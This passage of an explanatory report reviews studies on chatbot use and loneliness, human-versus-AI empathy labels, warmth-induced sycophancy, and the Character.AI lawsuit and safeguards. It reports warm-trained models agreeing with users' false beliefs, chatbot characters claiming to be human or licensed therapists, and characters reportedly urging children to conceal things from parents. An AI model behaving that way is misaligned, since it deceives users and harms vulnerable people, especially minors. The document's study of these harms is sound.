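Suppose a man's relationship ends in the second week of the trial, and he starts filling his empty evenings by talking to ChatGPT for an hour each night. By the end of the month he is lonelier and sees fewer people. In the data it looks as if heavy use made him lonely, although the break-up caused both the loneliness and the heavy use.

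Other people are already lonely and turn to a chatbot because of it. That may be why, in a survey by the French research centre CRÉDOC, 40% of those who used AI for emotional or social purposes said they were always or often lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else.

Because the trial measured people's contact with others at the start, Phang and colleagues could check part of this. Participants who began with less contact did tend to use ChatGPT more, but the correlation was only −0.09, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation between time spent on ChatGPT and the change in contact was stronger, at −0.217, so the two shared about 5% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Heavier use still predicted less contact at the end after Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial contact.

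Lonely people's initial preference for chatbots therefore cannot explain the whole pattern. But the adjustment does not account for the man in the example, who was not isolated when the study began. The researchers randomly assigned voices and topics but let participants decide how much to use the chatbot, so the result about heavy use is no stronger as evidence of causation than a survey result would be.

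The participants with the least social contact at the start tended to gain some, while those with the most tended to lose some. Phang and colleagues explain this as regression to the mean. Someone who answers a questionnaire in an unusually bad week will probably score better a month later, whatever they do in between. If so, the pattern isn't evidence that ChatGPT helps isolated people and harms sociable ones.

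### What changed between versions

The first version of the paper gave more weight to differences between the assigned conditions. According to Phang and colleagues' summary, people who used either voice were less lonely, less dependent and had less problematic use than people who typed, after controlling for time spent with the chatbot. The advantage shrank with heavy use, and heavy users of the neutral voice had less contact with people and more problematic use than heavy users of text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. An article based on that version could fairly have reported that moderate voice use was good for people, but the revised version does not support that claim.

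Controlling for time spent can bias a randomised comparison, because people chose how long to talk after the researchers had assigned their chatbot. Suppose ordinary people talk to an engaging voice chatbot for 20 minutes a day, while only very lonely people type to a text chatbot for that long. Comparing everyone who spent 20 minutes then means comparing ordinary voice users with very lonely text users, so voice appears to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes appears in both versions, with the same weakness.

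### Emotional use in a small group

To analyze real conversations, OpenAI built a list of heavy users by adding, each day, the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in ChatGPT's advanced voice mode. It compared them with a random sample of people who used the same mode. To protect privacy, no employee read the conversations. A language model classified them using questions such as whether the chatbot had called the user "honey" or whether the user was seeking support. The model started with five broad questions, about matters such as loneliness and dependence, and applied 20 narrower ones only where the answer to a related broad question was yes.

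OpenAI classified more than 3 million conversations this way, which took roughly 36 million classifications. The MIT Media Lab's announcement refers to nearly 40 million interactions, a figure that probably counts the classifications. Such a classifier makes mistakes, and a long conversation gives it more chances to detect a cue. Still, its results matched users' reports about themselves. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also expressed more affection in their conversations.

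Phang and colleagues then ranked about 6,000 of the heavy users by how often each cue occurred. For most cues, the majority of users showed them in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth of users showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over the following weeks, emotional cues held steady or declined for most people and increased for a minority. The data could not show whether the chatbot or something in those people's lives was responsible.

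Averages can be misleading because of this concentration. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users at the time, so a problem affecting one in a thousand would involve 400,000 people but hardly change the average. That rate is only an illustration, since the study covered people who used voice mode and ranked the heaviest users among them. OpenAI later estimated how many of all its users show signs of emotional dependence.

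A survey of 4,076 users found smaller differences between the two groups than the classifiers did. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority in either group considered it a friend. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up on the website, so they may not be typical.

The two studies also show how users' choices can create correlations. In an earlier sample of about 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones. But when the trial assigned voice and text at random, there was no clear sign that voice made people emotional. People who want an emotional conversation seem to choose voice, and they may choose long conversations for the same reason.

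### Companions that relieve loneliness

Before studying how companion apps respond to goodbyes, Julian De Freitas and his colleagues published the best-known evidence that the apps help with loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared a session with an AI companion to other ways of spending the time. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, while watching YouTube videos did not reduce it. In a separate week-long study, the companion consistently reduced loneliness. The journal version, published in 2026, attributes much of the benefit to users feeling heard.

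These are real benefits, and the comparison with YouTube suggests they come from more than distraction. Someone who cannot sleep at three in the morning may have no better option. But one of the researchers, writing in To Vima, said it was too early to know whether companions would give people looking for connection a good substitute or isolate them.

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports the two-week student trial in which texting a classmate relieved loneliness but texting a companion chatbot did no better than keeping a journal. The researchers based the chatbot, Sam, on principles from relationship science, so the comparison was a fair test. Sam did ease students' negative moods, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

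Talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it in the long run. Suppose the woman who talks to Leo rates her loneliness at 60 out of 100 each evening and at 50 after their chat, and by the next evening it is back to 60. A study that compares ratings before and after each chat would find a benefit of 10 points every day. A questionnaire about her life in general, given once before the month and once after, would find no change. Now suppose that she also stops having a weekly dinner with a friend, and her rating before each chat rises to 63. Each chat still makes her feel better by 10 points, but she is lonelier than she was a month ago.

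How much a companion chatbot helps also depends on what it is compared with. It can help more than 15 minutes of watching videos but less than a month of getting to know a classmate. The same chatbot could therefore help a housebound person with few alternatives and do nothing for a student surrounded by potential friends.

### Experiments that changed the amount of use

The OpenAI and MIT trial did not establish whether heavier use causes harm, because it did not assign anyone to use ChatGPT more. Two large experiments in 2026 did change how much participants used AI, one by assigning extra conversations and the other by taking away access.

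Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The rest carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressed mood, lowered life satisfaction and led to more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants. He adds that those assigned to the conversations tended to find them pleasant but to spend less time with friends and family. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI "may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and make people less inclined to go out.

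This is the strongest evidence so far that personal conversations with chatbots can make the average person slightly worse off. The effect is probably small, since *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, the trial's registration, describes a study planned to be large enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The result does not contradict the 21-day trial that found no overall effect of a companion, because that trial had 183 participants and would usually have missed an effect below about 0.4 standard deviations.

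The French trial had no group that thought about personal matters every day without a chatbot, so some of the harm could come from dwelling on one's problems, which a diary might also encourage. The month-long trial of warm and distant chatbots is consistent with this, since people who discussed their feelings ended slightly worse off than those who debated policy with the same chatbots.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The effect on loneliness was modest (−0.10, with a 3% probability of a result at least that large if the break did nothing). It was still present two weeks after people resumed using AI.

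About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not for company. During the break, they asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to the chatbot. A chatbot can therefore displace human contact even if it doesn't sound caring, because a worker who uses it no longer asks a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet. Making the chatbot sound less caring would not prevent this. However, participants knew they were taking a break from AI, and those who expected the break to be good for them may have rated their lives more highly as a result.

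### Following people for a year

A month is a short time for a habit to form, but a longer study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated later, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected tended to use chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small in both directions and warned against calling them a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could be driving both chatbot use and isolation.

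*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) focused on dependence and returned to 114 people from a five-week experiment in the summer of 2024. In that experiment, some participants were assigned to talk to ChatGPT or a similar product about personal struggles for at least ten minutes a day, while others used AI as they normally did. The assigned conversations increased attachment to the chatbot, but neither group reported becoming more dependent on it.

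People who gave stronger reasons of any kind for using AI, whether to escape stress, have company, be entertained or get things done, had more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage their feelings explained more of this link than how often they used it, even among people who had originally wanted help with tasks. Neither loneliness nor mental-health status at the start reliably predicted problematic use.

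If this is right, a company that counts only hours will overlook some people who need help and bother others who are just busy. But the finding comes partly from the questionnaire, because Suh and colleagues based their scale of problematic use on one that covers turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness, which is emotional use. They also asked about emotional and problematic use in the same survey and had no earlier measure of problematic use, so they cannot show which came first.

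In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for dependence in chat logs instead of questionnaires. They examined 114 conversations that users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, leaving out fictional role-play. About 63% contained at least one sign of overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking comfort or deferring to the chatbot's judgement. Only 9.8% of the users' messages contained such a sign, and visible harm occurred in 10.5% of the conversations. Signs of reliance therefore appear to be common among people whose conversations show no harm, though chat logs can miss harm that happens outside the conversation.

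Most of this newer research measures use, which limits what designers can learn from it. The table shows what the longer studies assigned at random.

| Study | Assigned at random | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, the voice's manner, kind of conversation | Design and topic |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, memory, topic | Design and topic |
| Li and colleagues | A companion, a fellow student or a journal | Use against alternatives |
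| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations or life as usual | Use |
| Zhao and colleagues | A break from AI of 14 days or one day | Use |
| Folk and Dunn | Nothing | Use, by observation |
| Suh and colleagues | Nothing new in the follow-up year | Motives and use, by observation |

The two trials that varied the AI's design found no effect on loneliness or on a combined social health score that included it. Warmth increased attachment, while voice did not reliably change dependence. The trials that found more loneliness compared using AI with using it less, so they cannot identify a design feature to remove.

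Some of the attachment may also come from the user. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used companion apps talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first the participants saw it differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge in the third week, even though the generic chatbot had none of the design features of a companion app.

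## Experiments on empathy labelled as human or machine

Participants in the longer trials knew they were talking to software, so those trials could not show how much that knowledge matters. Other researchers have tested this by giving people the same text and varying only whether it was labelled as written by a human or a machine. In most of these experiments, the machine label made the text seem less caring, but people still felt some closeness to the author.

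### The same answers under two labels

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, used the Fast Friends procedure, in which two strangers answer a series of increasingly personal questions. The participants were 492 students in Germany aged 18 to 35. They each answered eight questions online and read a partner's answer to each one after giving their own. Some made small talk, while others had "deep talk" on subjects such as their most treasured memory.

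The partner's answers were prepared in advance, and short random waits made the exchange seem live. Six students had written the human answers in a laboratory. The AI answers came from PaLM 2, an older Google model, which generated six student characters from a one-sentence prompt. Both studies were double-blind and randomised. In the first, everyone believed the partner was human. The second covered only deep talk and compared people from the first study with a new group who believed the partner was an AI.

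Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with each pair overlapping more than the last. The table gives the average choice. The figures in the last row are estimates based on the study's combined averages.

| Conversation | Label | Human answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | Human | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk | Human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
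| Deep talk | AI | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

When people believed that their partner was human, the AI's deep-talk answers made them feel closer than real students' answers did, by about 0.36 standard deviations. In small talk, the students' answers made them feel closer, but the difference was not reliable. In the second study, the AI label lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, or by about 0.25 standard deviations. These effects are modest, with the label accounting for about 1.5% of the variation in closeness and the source of the deep-talk answers for about 3%.

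The data cannot support the claim in the paper's full title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The AI's lead seems to disappear under the AI label, but the test of whether the lead depended on the label was not significant (p = 0.155). A larger study might find a small lead under both labels.

Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's success to self-disclosure. Using a word-counting program, they found that the AI characters wrote more about themselves, their feelings and other people than the students did, scoring 38 on average against the students' 32. Participants felt closer to partners with higher scores. A student who describes a treasured memory to a stranger risks embarrassment, which an invented character does not. Their explanation is plausible, but the deep-talk comparison involved only 12 partners. Anything else that set the AI characters apart, such as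 neater stories, would also have correlated with closeness. Participants also revealed slightly more about themselves to the AI, but this did not reliably predict how close they felt.

People who thought they were writing to an AI wrote about 8% less, which the team takes as a sign of lower motivation. They may also have written less because they felt less close. The answers already existed, so no partner could respond to what participants wrote, whereas responding to users is most of what a companion app does.

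### Replies to people's own troubles

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which a total of 6,282 people took part, testing replies to participants' own experiences. In the first, each participant described a recent emotional event and waited 60 seconds, believing that either an AI or another participant was writing a reply. An AI wrote every reply. People who thought theirs came from a human rated it as more empathic and supportive, and the human label also led to more positive and fewer negative feelings.

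Psychologists often divide empathy into understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring about the person's welfare. The label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing and caring, which people may doubt a machine can do. Some participants who were told that a human wrote their reply suspected the writer had used AI, though nobody had suggested it, and this suspicion alone lowered their ratings.

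For a class project, Stanford doctoral student Dora Zhao repeated the first study with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, Zhao, 2025). The human label raised perceived empathy by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. People correctly told that an AI had written their reply still rated it above 8 out of 10 on average, less than one point below the average from people told that a human had written it.

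Labels matter less when people judge advice meant for somebody else. They have less reason to care whether the author means it. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had 641 people rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice on quality, understanding and concern, and the label made no reliable difference.

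The label may also have been too easy to miss. The team excluded 31% of the original participants because they could not recall what they had read about the author. A second experiment, with 500 people in the final sample, repeated the label on every page beside a picture of a person or a robot, and 17% of the original participants failed the recall check. Among the rest, the AI label lowered the rating for quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5, and the rating for shared feeling from 3.41 to 3.08. The two experiments differed in other ways, so repetition may not explain the change. But if nearly a third of people forget a notice within ten minutes, there is a case for laws that require chatbots to repeat it.

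### Whether people confide more in a "human"

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues. Twenty-two adults talked to two chatbots that followed the same script about topics such as their health, work and social life. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote longer answers to Sam, found the conversation more comforting and thought Sam more capable of feeling.

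Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban concludes that the introduction worked without deceiving them. If so, a standing disclaimer might not cancel the effect of a chatbot that keeps presenting itself as a person. But the two chatbots also had different names, and "Sam" may simply be easier to talk to than "D12". A company can give its chatbot a human name without claiming that it is human.

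None of these findings is secure, because the study had 22 participants, and some results went the other way. People rated D12 as slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it. In the study by Kleinert's team, the human label made answers longer but no more personal. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies that compared human partners with artificial ones of matched ability. People found the artificial partners less likeable and less socially present, but disclosed about as much to them and felt similar rapport. Telling people that their partner is human may get them to write more, but there is little evidence that it gets them to reveal more.

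### Feeling close to a known machine

*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 100 people each, in which participants knew they were chatting with an AI. Each participant talked to two versions of GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 with contrasting personalities, then rated how similar they felt to each one, how well it understood them and whether they would chat with it again.

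Anxious people felt more connected to a chatbot that wrote like an anxious person than to a calm one, and extroverts felt closer to an extroverted one. For the third experiment, the team used each participant's answers to a personality questionnaire to build one chatbot with the same traits and another with the opposite traits. People felt closer to the chatbot that resembled them, and the tone of their messages reflected this.

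The instructions probably helped, because the researchers told participants that the aim was to find out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person, which invited them to play along. The researchers also instructed the chatbots never to reveal what they were. The experiments show that people who know they are talking to a machine still respond to its personality, and that a company could exploit this with a short questionnaire. They can't show how much closer people would have felt to a human, because both partners were chatbots.

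These results are compatible with the experiments on labels, which measure how much closeness people lose when they believe their partner is a machine. Castiello's team measured some of the closeness that remains. In the Fast Friends experiment, the AI's answers during deep talk raised closeness by 1.33 points when people thought they came from a human and by 1.02 when people knew they came from an AI, so about three quarters of the gain remained when the answers were correctly labelled. The month-long trial is also consistent with this, since its participants knew they were talking to a machine and some still became attached.

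*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), a review of such research, reports that people rate AI's wording as more empathic than human wording but rate any text as less empathic if they think an AI wrote it. An honestly labelled chatbot can therefore score higher than a human, as with the break-up advice, or about the same, as in deep talk (about 3.7 against 3.85). People still tend to prefer human empathy when they have the choice, even if they must wait for it.

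### What a human label is worth to a company

In the deep-talk results, an AI that passed for a human scored 4.48, about three quarters of a point more than the same AI labelled as AI. A company could therefore get a higher score without improving the AI's responses. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute summarised the research by Rubin's team for a business audience and warned that openness about AI may threaten engagement. A company that believes this has a reason to make its disclosure less noticeable.

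An A/B test that rewarded return visits could favour a reply that is evasive but not an outright lie, such as Leo's "I'm right here", over a plain "I'm an AI".

How much money this would bring in is unknown. The experiments measured feelings after a few minutes, and none tested whether a human label makes people come back or pay. The advantage also depends on people believing the label, and users who discover the truth may leave. Mislabelling also harms people who write their own messages, because recipients value the words less when they suspect AI wrote them. In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Anat Perry, a researcher on Rubin's team, warns that emotional connection may begin to disappear as people come to assume that every message is AI-generated.

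### Warm models make more mistakes

A company that labels its chatbot honestly can try to regain the lost closeness by making it warmer. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports that people felt closer to an AI when it was warmer and when it expressed more empathy. But warmth can make a model less accurate, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) demonstrated in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature.

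Researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. Each warm model and its original answered the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

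| What the question included | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing personal | 7.4 |
| An expression of admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion (average of sadness, anger and happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. If a model made 20 errors in 100 plain questions, its warm version would typically make about 27. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 percentage points is well above this average increase of about 7 points. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reported that sadness nearly doubled the gap between warm and original models. The published version uses a different baseline and puts the increase at 60%.

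Further tests suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. When the team trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, they made about as many errors as before, or fewer. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, except for the smallest Llama on one test, did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A company that relied on those tests would probably miss the problem. System-prompt instructions to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently than training did.

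Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that because people often soften the truth or tell white lies to be kind, a model trained on human writing may learn warmth and agreement together. This would also explain why the steering vector in the month-long trial raised sycophancy along with warmth. The result is compatible with the finding by Cheng's team that warm wording alone did not sway people, because their experiment kept the chatbot's verdict fixed, whereas training for warmth can change it.

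All five models are now old. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 500 conversations. Instead of training models to be warm, as the Nature experiment did, it tested whether an instruction to put accuracy first made them colder. By default, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold, and seven of the eight failed to acknowledge a user's feelings properly in at most 5.5% of the conversations that tested this. The instruction reduced sycophancy in every model, but seven then failed more often to acknowledge feelings, and about half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four models, adding explicit permission to be warm still left two of them colder than before.

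The trade-off may not be inevitable, however. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 small open models agreeable and disagreeable personas. Agreeable personas made some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, much more sycophantic, but had far less effect on others, such as GPT-OSS 20B. Ibrahim's team proposes training on examples of kind disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, but did not test this.

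### Whether simulated care deceives an informed user

A warm model that agrees the Earth is flat is plainly wrong, but it is harder to say what is wrong with "I'm so sorry to hear that" from a system that feels nothing. Deception usually means giving someone a false belief, and a user who knows that the system has no feelings does not form one. On this view, the words work like the verse in a greeting card, which can comfort people who know that a stranger was paid to write it.

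Defenders of empathic AI add that human empathy is limited, because people tire and tend to favour those close to them. Inzlicht's *In praise of empathic AI* describes how four researchers who had previously disagreed about empathy worked together to examine where such software could help or do harm.

Thornton (2026) compares empathic AI to a placebo in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* and argues that even clear benefits may not justify its use. The comparison is strongest when a company hides that the empathy comes from a machine, like a doctor passing off a sugar pill as medicine, and weaker when users know the source.

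Another objection applies even when users aren't deceived. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* explains that people value empathy partly because the person offering it gives something up, such as the hour a friend spends listening. A chatbot gives up nothing. The psychologist Molly Crockett and others call the chatbot's kind "thin" empathy and the friend's "thick". Someone who knowingly chooses thin empathy may still be worse off if it replaces the thick kind.

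A user can know that Leo is software without being sure that Leo feels nothing. In the month-long trial, warm chatbots made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, so caring language can create a belief that the label was supposed to prevent.

The wording also matters. "That sounds exhausting" can be true of a bad day at work whether a person or a machine writes it, but Leo's claim to have been thinking about the user since lunch is false. It can mislead a user who half believes it, though it is harmless to one who reads it as fiction. According to Rubin and colleagues, claims to share a user's feelings are what people discount most when they know the source. A chatbot labelled as a machine might therefore lose little by dropping such claims, though nobody appears to have tested this.

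## Character.AI: disclaimers beside characters that claim to be real

Users of Character.AI, a companion app for role-play, could get two conflicting accounts of who was writing, whereas each participant in the experiments on labels got only one. The app displayed a line stating that everything the characters said was made up, but a character could claim to be human or a licensed therapist. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, over the death of her son. The company barred minors from the app's main feature in 2025 and settled her case in January 2026, so no jury considered her claims. It filed for bankruptcy that October.

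### How a character works

Users write most of the characters. They give each one a name, a greeting, a description and perhaps some sample dialogue, and can publish it for others to talk to. The app feeds that text and the recent conversation to a language model, which replies in the character's voice. The description works like a system prompt and can make the character a dragon or a psychiatrist. Characters range from celebrities and cartoon figures to ones that claim to be doctors or therapists, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

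The chat was open-ended, with no task to finish. A user who disliked a reply could swipe for a different one. People talk with the same characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In 2024 the company added voice calls. The app could also send notifications, like the jealous messages that one of Chen and Hiniker's participants received while visiting her boyfriend.

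Much of this is harmless fun. A teenager can write a fantasy epic with a chatbot for as long as they like, or practise a difficult conversation before having it with a parent.

### A notice and a character that disagree

For most of 2024, Character.AI displayed the line "Remember: everything Characters say is made up!" in every chat. The company wrote this disclaimer, but a model generated each character's replies by following the creator's description. Nothing in this setup stopped a character from contradicting the disclaimer by claiming to be real.

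Suppose a user publishes a character called Dr Hale and describes him as a licensed psychologist with twenty years of experience. A girl asks him whether he is a real person. He will probably say yes, as a psychologist in a novel would, even though the same screen carries a notice that his words are fiction. She may believe him and assume the notice is meant for obviously invented characters, such as dragons. If she believes the notice instead, she has reason to doubt his advice as well.

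The "made up" notice suited fantasy characters such as dragons better than therapi​st characters. People accept a fictional character's claim to be human as part of the story. But someone who talks to a therapist character may want what a real therapist provides, and the notice doesn't specify whether the therapist, the licence or the advice is made up.

Character Technologies called itself an "entertainment platform" in court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). On that view, Dr Hale's claim is part of a fiction. State attorneys general reply that the company marketed the app as harmless entertainment although it knew of serious safety risks. The experiments on labels partly support the states, since they suggest that a notice can fail because users forget it and may do little even when they remember it.

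### What Megan Garcia alleged

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, started using Character.AI in 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, when he was 14. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas Adiwarsana, and Google in federal court. Google had employed both founders before they started the company and hired them back in August 2024.

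In her complaint, she described months of romantic and sexual role-play, mostly with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. She said that Setzer withdrew from his family and gave up basketball, and that the app had presented itself to him as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover.

Garcia's case concentrated on the design of the app rather than on particular messages. She alleged that the app imitated human mannerisms, including the dots that appear when somebody is typing, and that its characters insisted they were real. She also alleged that it let children in without checking their age, exposed them to sexual conversations, lacked adequate protection for a child who talked about suicide, and had no means of alerting a parent.

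It is not clear that Setzer was deceived. The complaint said that he, like many children his age, lacked the maturity to understand that the character was not real, but Kevin Roose, who reported on the case for the New York Times in October 2024, wrote that Setzer knew it was not. Both could be partly right, since a boy can know that a character is software and still organise his life around it. If so, a clearer disclaimer would have given him no new information, and the other alleged defects would matter more.

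### The free-speech defence and the ruling of May 2025

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars suits over harmful expression, including expression said to have led to a suicide. American courts had rejected similar claims over songs, films and the game Dungeons & Dragons. The company also relied on its users' right to receive speech, so its argument did not depend on a chatbot having rights.

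Garcia's lawyers answered that speech requires a speaker who intends to express something, and that a language model has no such intent. They also argued that an age check or a parental alert conveys no message that could be protected as speech.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others proceed, including negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech. She was "not prepared" to hold that they do "at this stage". She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where her claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

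A judge deciding such a motion assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it contributed to Setzer's death. She also left the free-speech question open, and the company could have raised it again with more evidence. Other courts may follow her reasoning but don't have to.

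Her distinction between the app and its ideas works well for age checks, but less well for a character that says it is human. That claim is expression, but the company chose to build a system that lets characters make it, and could have instructed the model to drop the role when a user sincerely asks whether it is human. A trial might have forced a court to decide whether to treat the claim as part of the app's design or as an idea expressed in it.

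In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. The case never went to trial, so nobody tested in court what Setzer believed, what else was going wrong in his life, or whether a different design would have saved him. The journalist Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, describes Setzer's death as following a breakdown "closely tied" to his relationship with a character, but no court has made that finding.

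### The safeguards, and what is known about their effects

Character Technologies announced its first group of changes in the week Garcia sued and added others over the next 13 months.

| Announced | Safeguard | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Revised disclaimer in every chat | No published measurement |
| October 2024 | Notice after an hour of use | No published measurement |
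| December 2024 | Separate model for under-18s | Outside testers still found harmful replies |
| March 2025 | Weekly report to parents | No published measurement |
| October 2025, complete in November | No open-ended chat for under-18s | No published measurement of teenagers' well-being |

The company does not appear to have released a before-and-after comparison for any of the five. It could easily have made one, as Chai did when it tested its scorers on random groups of users.

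The revised disclaimer was better worded. It told users that they were talking to an AI chatbot, not a real person, and should treat what it said as fiction. Characters with words such as "therapist" or "doctor" in their names got an extra warning against relying on them for professional advice. But the characters could still contradict the disclaimer. In October 2026, two years later, the attorneys general were still asking for the removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers.

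The hourly notice would have been the simplest safeguard to evaluate. The company could have withheld it from a random tenth of users and counted how many in each group were still chatting ten minutes later. Without such a test, nobody outside the company can tell whether the notice ended conversations or people swiped it away. Lawmakers in California and New York have since required reminders.

Character.AI adjusted the separate model for minors to make sexual or romantic replies less likely, and added filters on what minors typed and read. Two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested the model in 2025 for *Darling Please Come Back Soon*. Adults using accounts registered to children talked to characters for 50 hours and counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The groups wanted stricter rules, chose what counted as harmful and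 steered some of the conversations, so ordinary teenagers may have encountered far fewer. The test shows that the model let through a lot of content the groups considered harmful, but they had no figures from before the change, so they couldn't tell whether it was safer than the old model.

Parents could receive a weekly email showing how long their child spent in the app and which characters the child talked to most. It did not include the conversations. That protected teenagers' privacy, which matters to someone asking about their sexuality or trouble at home. But the teenager had to set up the report by entering a parent's email address, so it was least likely to reach the parents of a child with something to hide. The Minnesota office alleges that some characters encouraged children to conceal things from their parents.

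The ban on open-ended chat for minors was by far the strongest measure because it removed the feature rather than just warning about it. The company first limited minors to two hours a day, then shortened the limit until the ban took full effect on 25 November 2025. It also introduced age checks and offered minors a guided format called Stories. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company as calling these "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. The comparison was right, since few competitors had ended chat with minors altogether.

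In their notice to the bankruptcy court, the attorneys general objected that the ban covers only users the company correctly identifies as minors, that users can get around it and that it does not apply to Stories. They added that the ban "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office, makes the same criticism.

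The ban's effect on the teenagers who lost their characters is unknown. Some may have slept more and seen more of their friends, while others may have claimed to be adults or moved to an app with fewer protections. Some users described distress during the June 2025 outage, which suggests that losing the characters permanently could have been hard on a minority.

Giella reports that in 2026 the company outlined further measures to strengthen its monitoring of conversations, let users block one another, and direct users who mention suicide or self-harm to help.

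### Kentucky and Pennsylvania go to court

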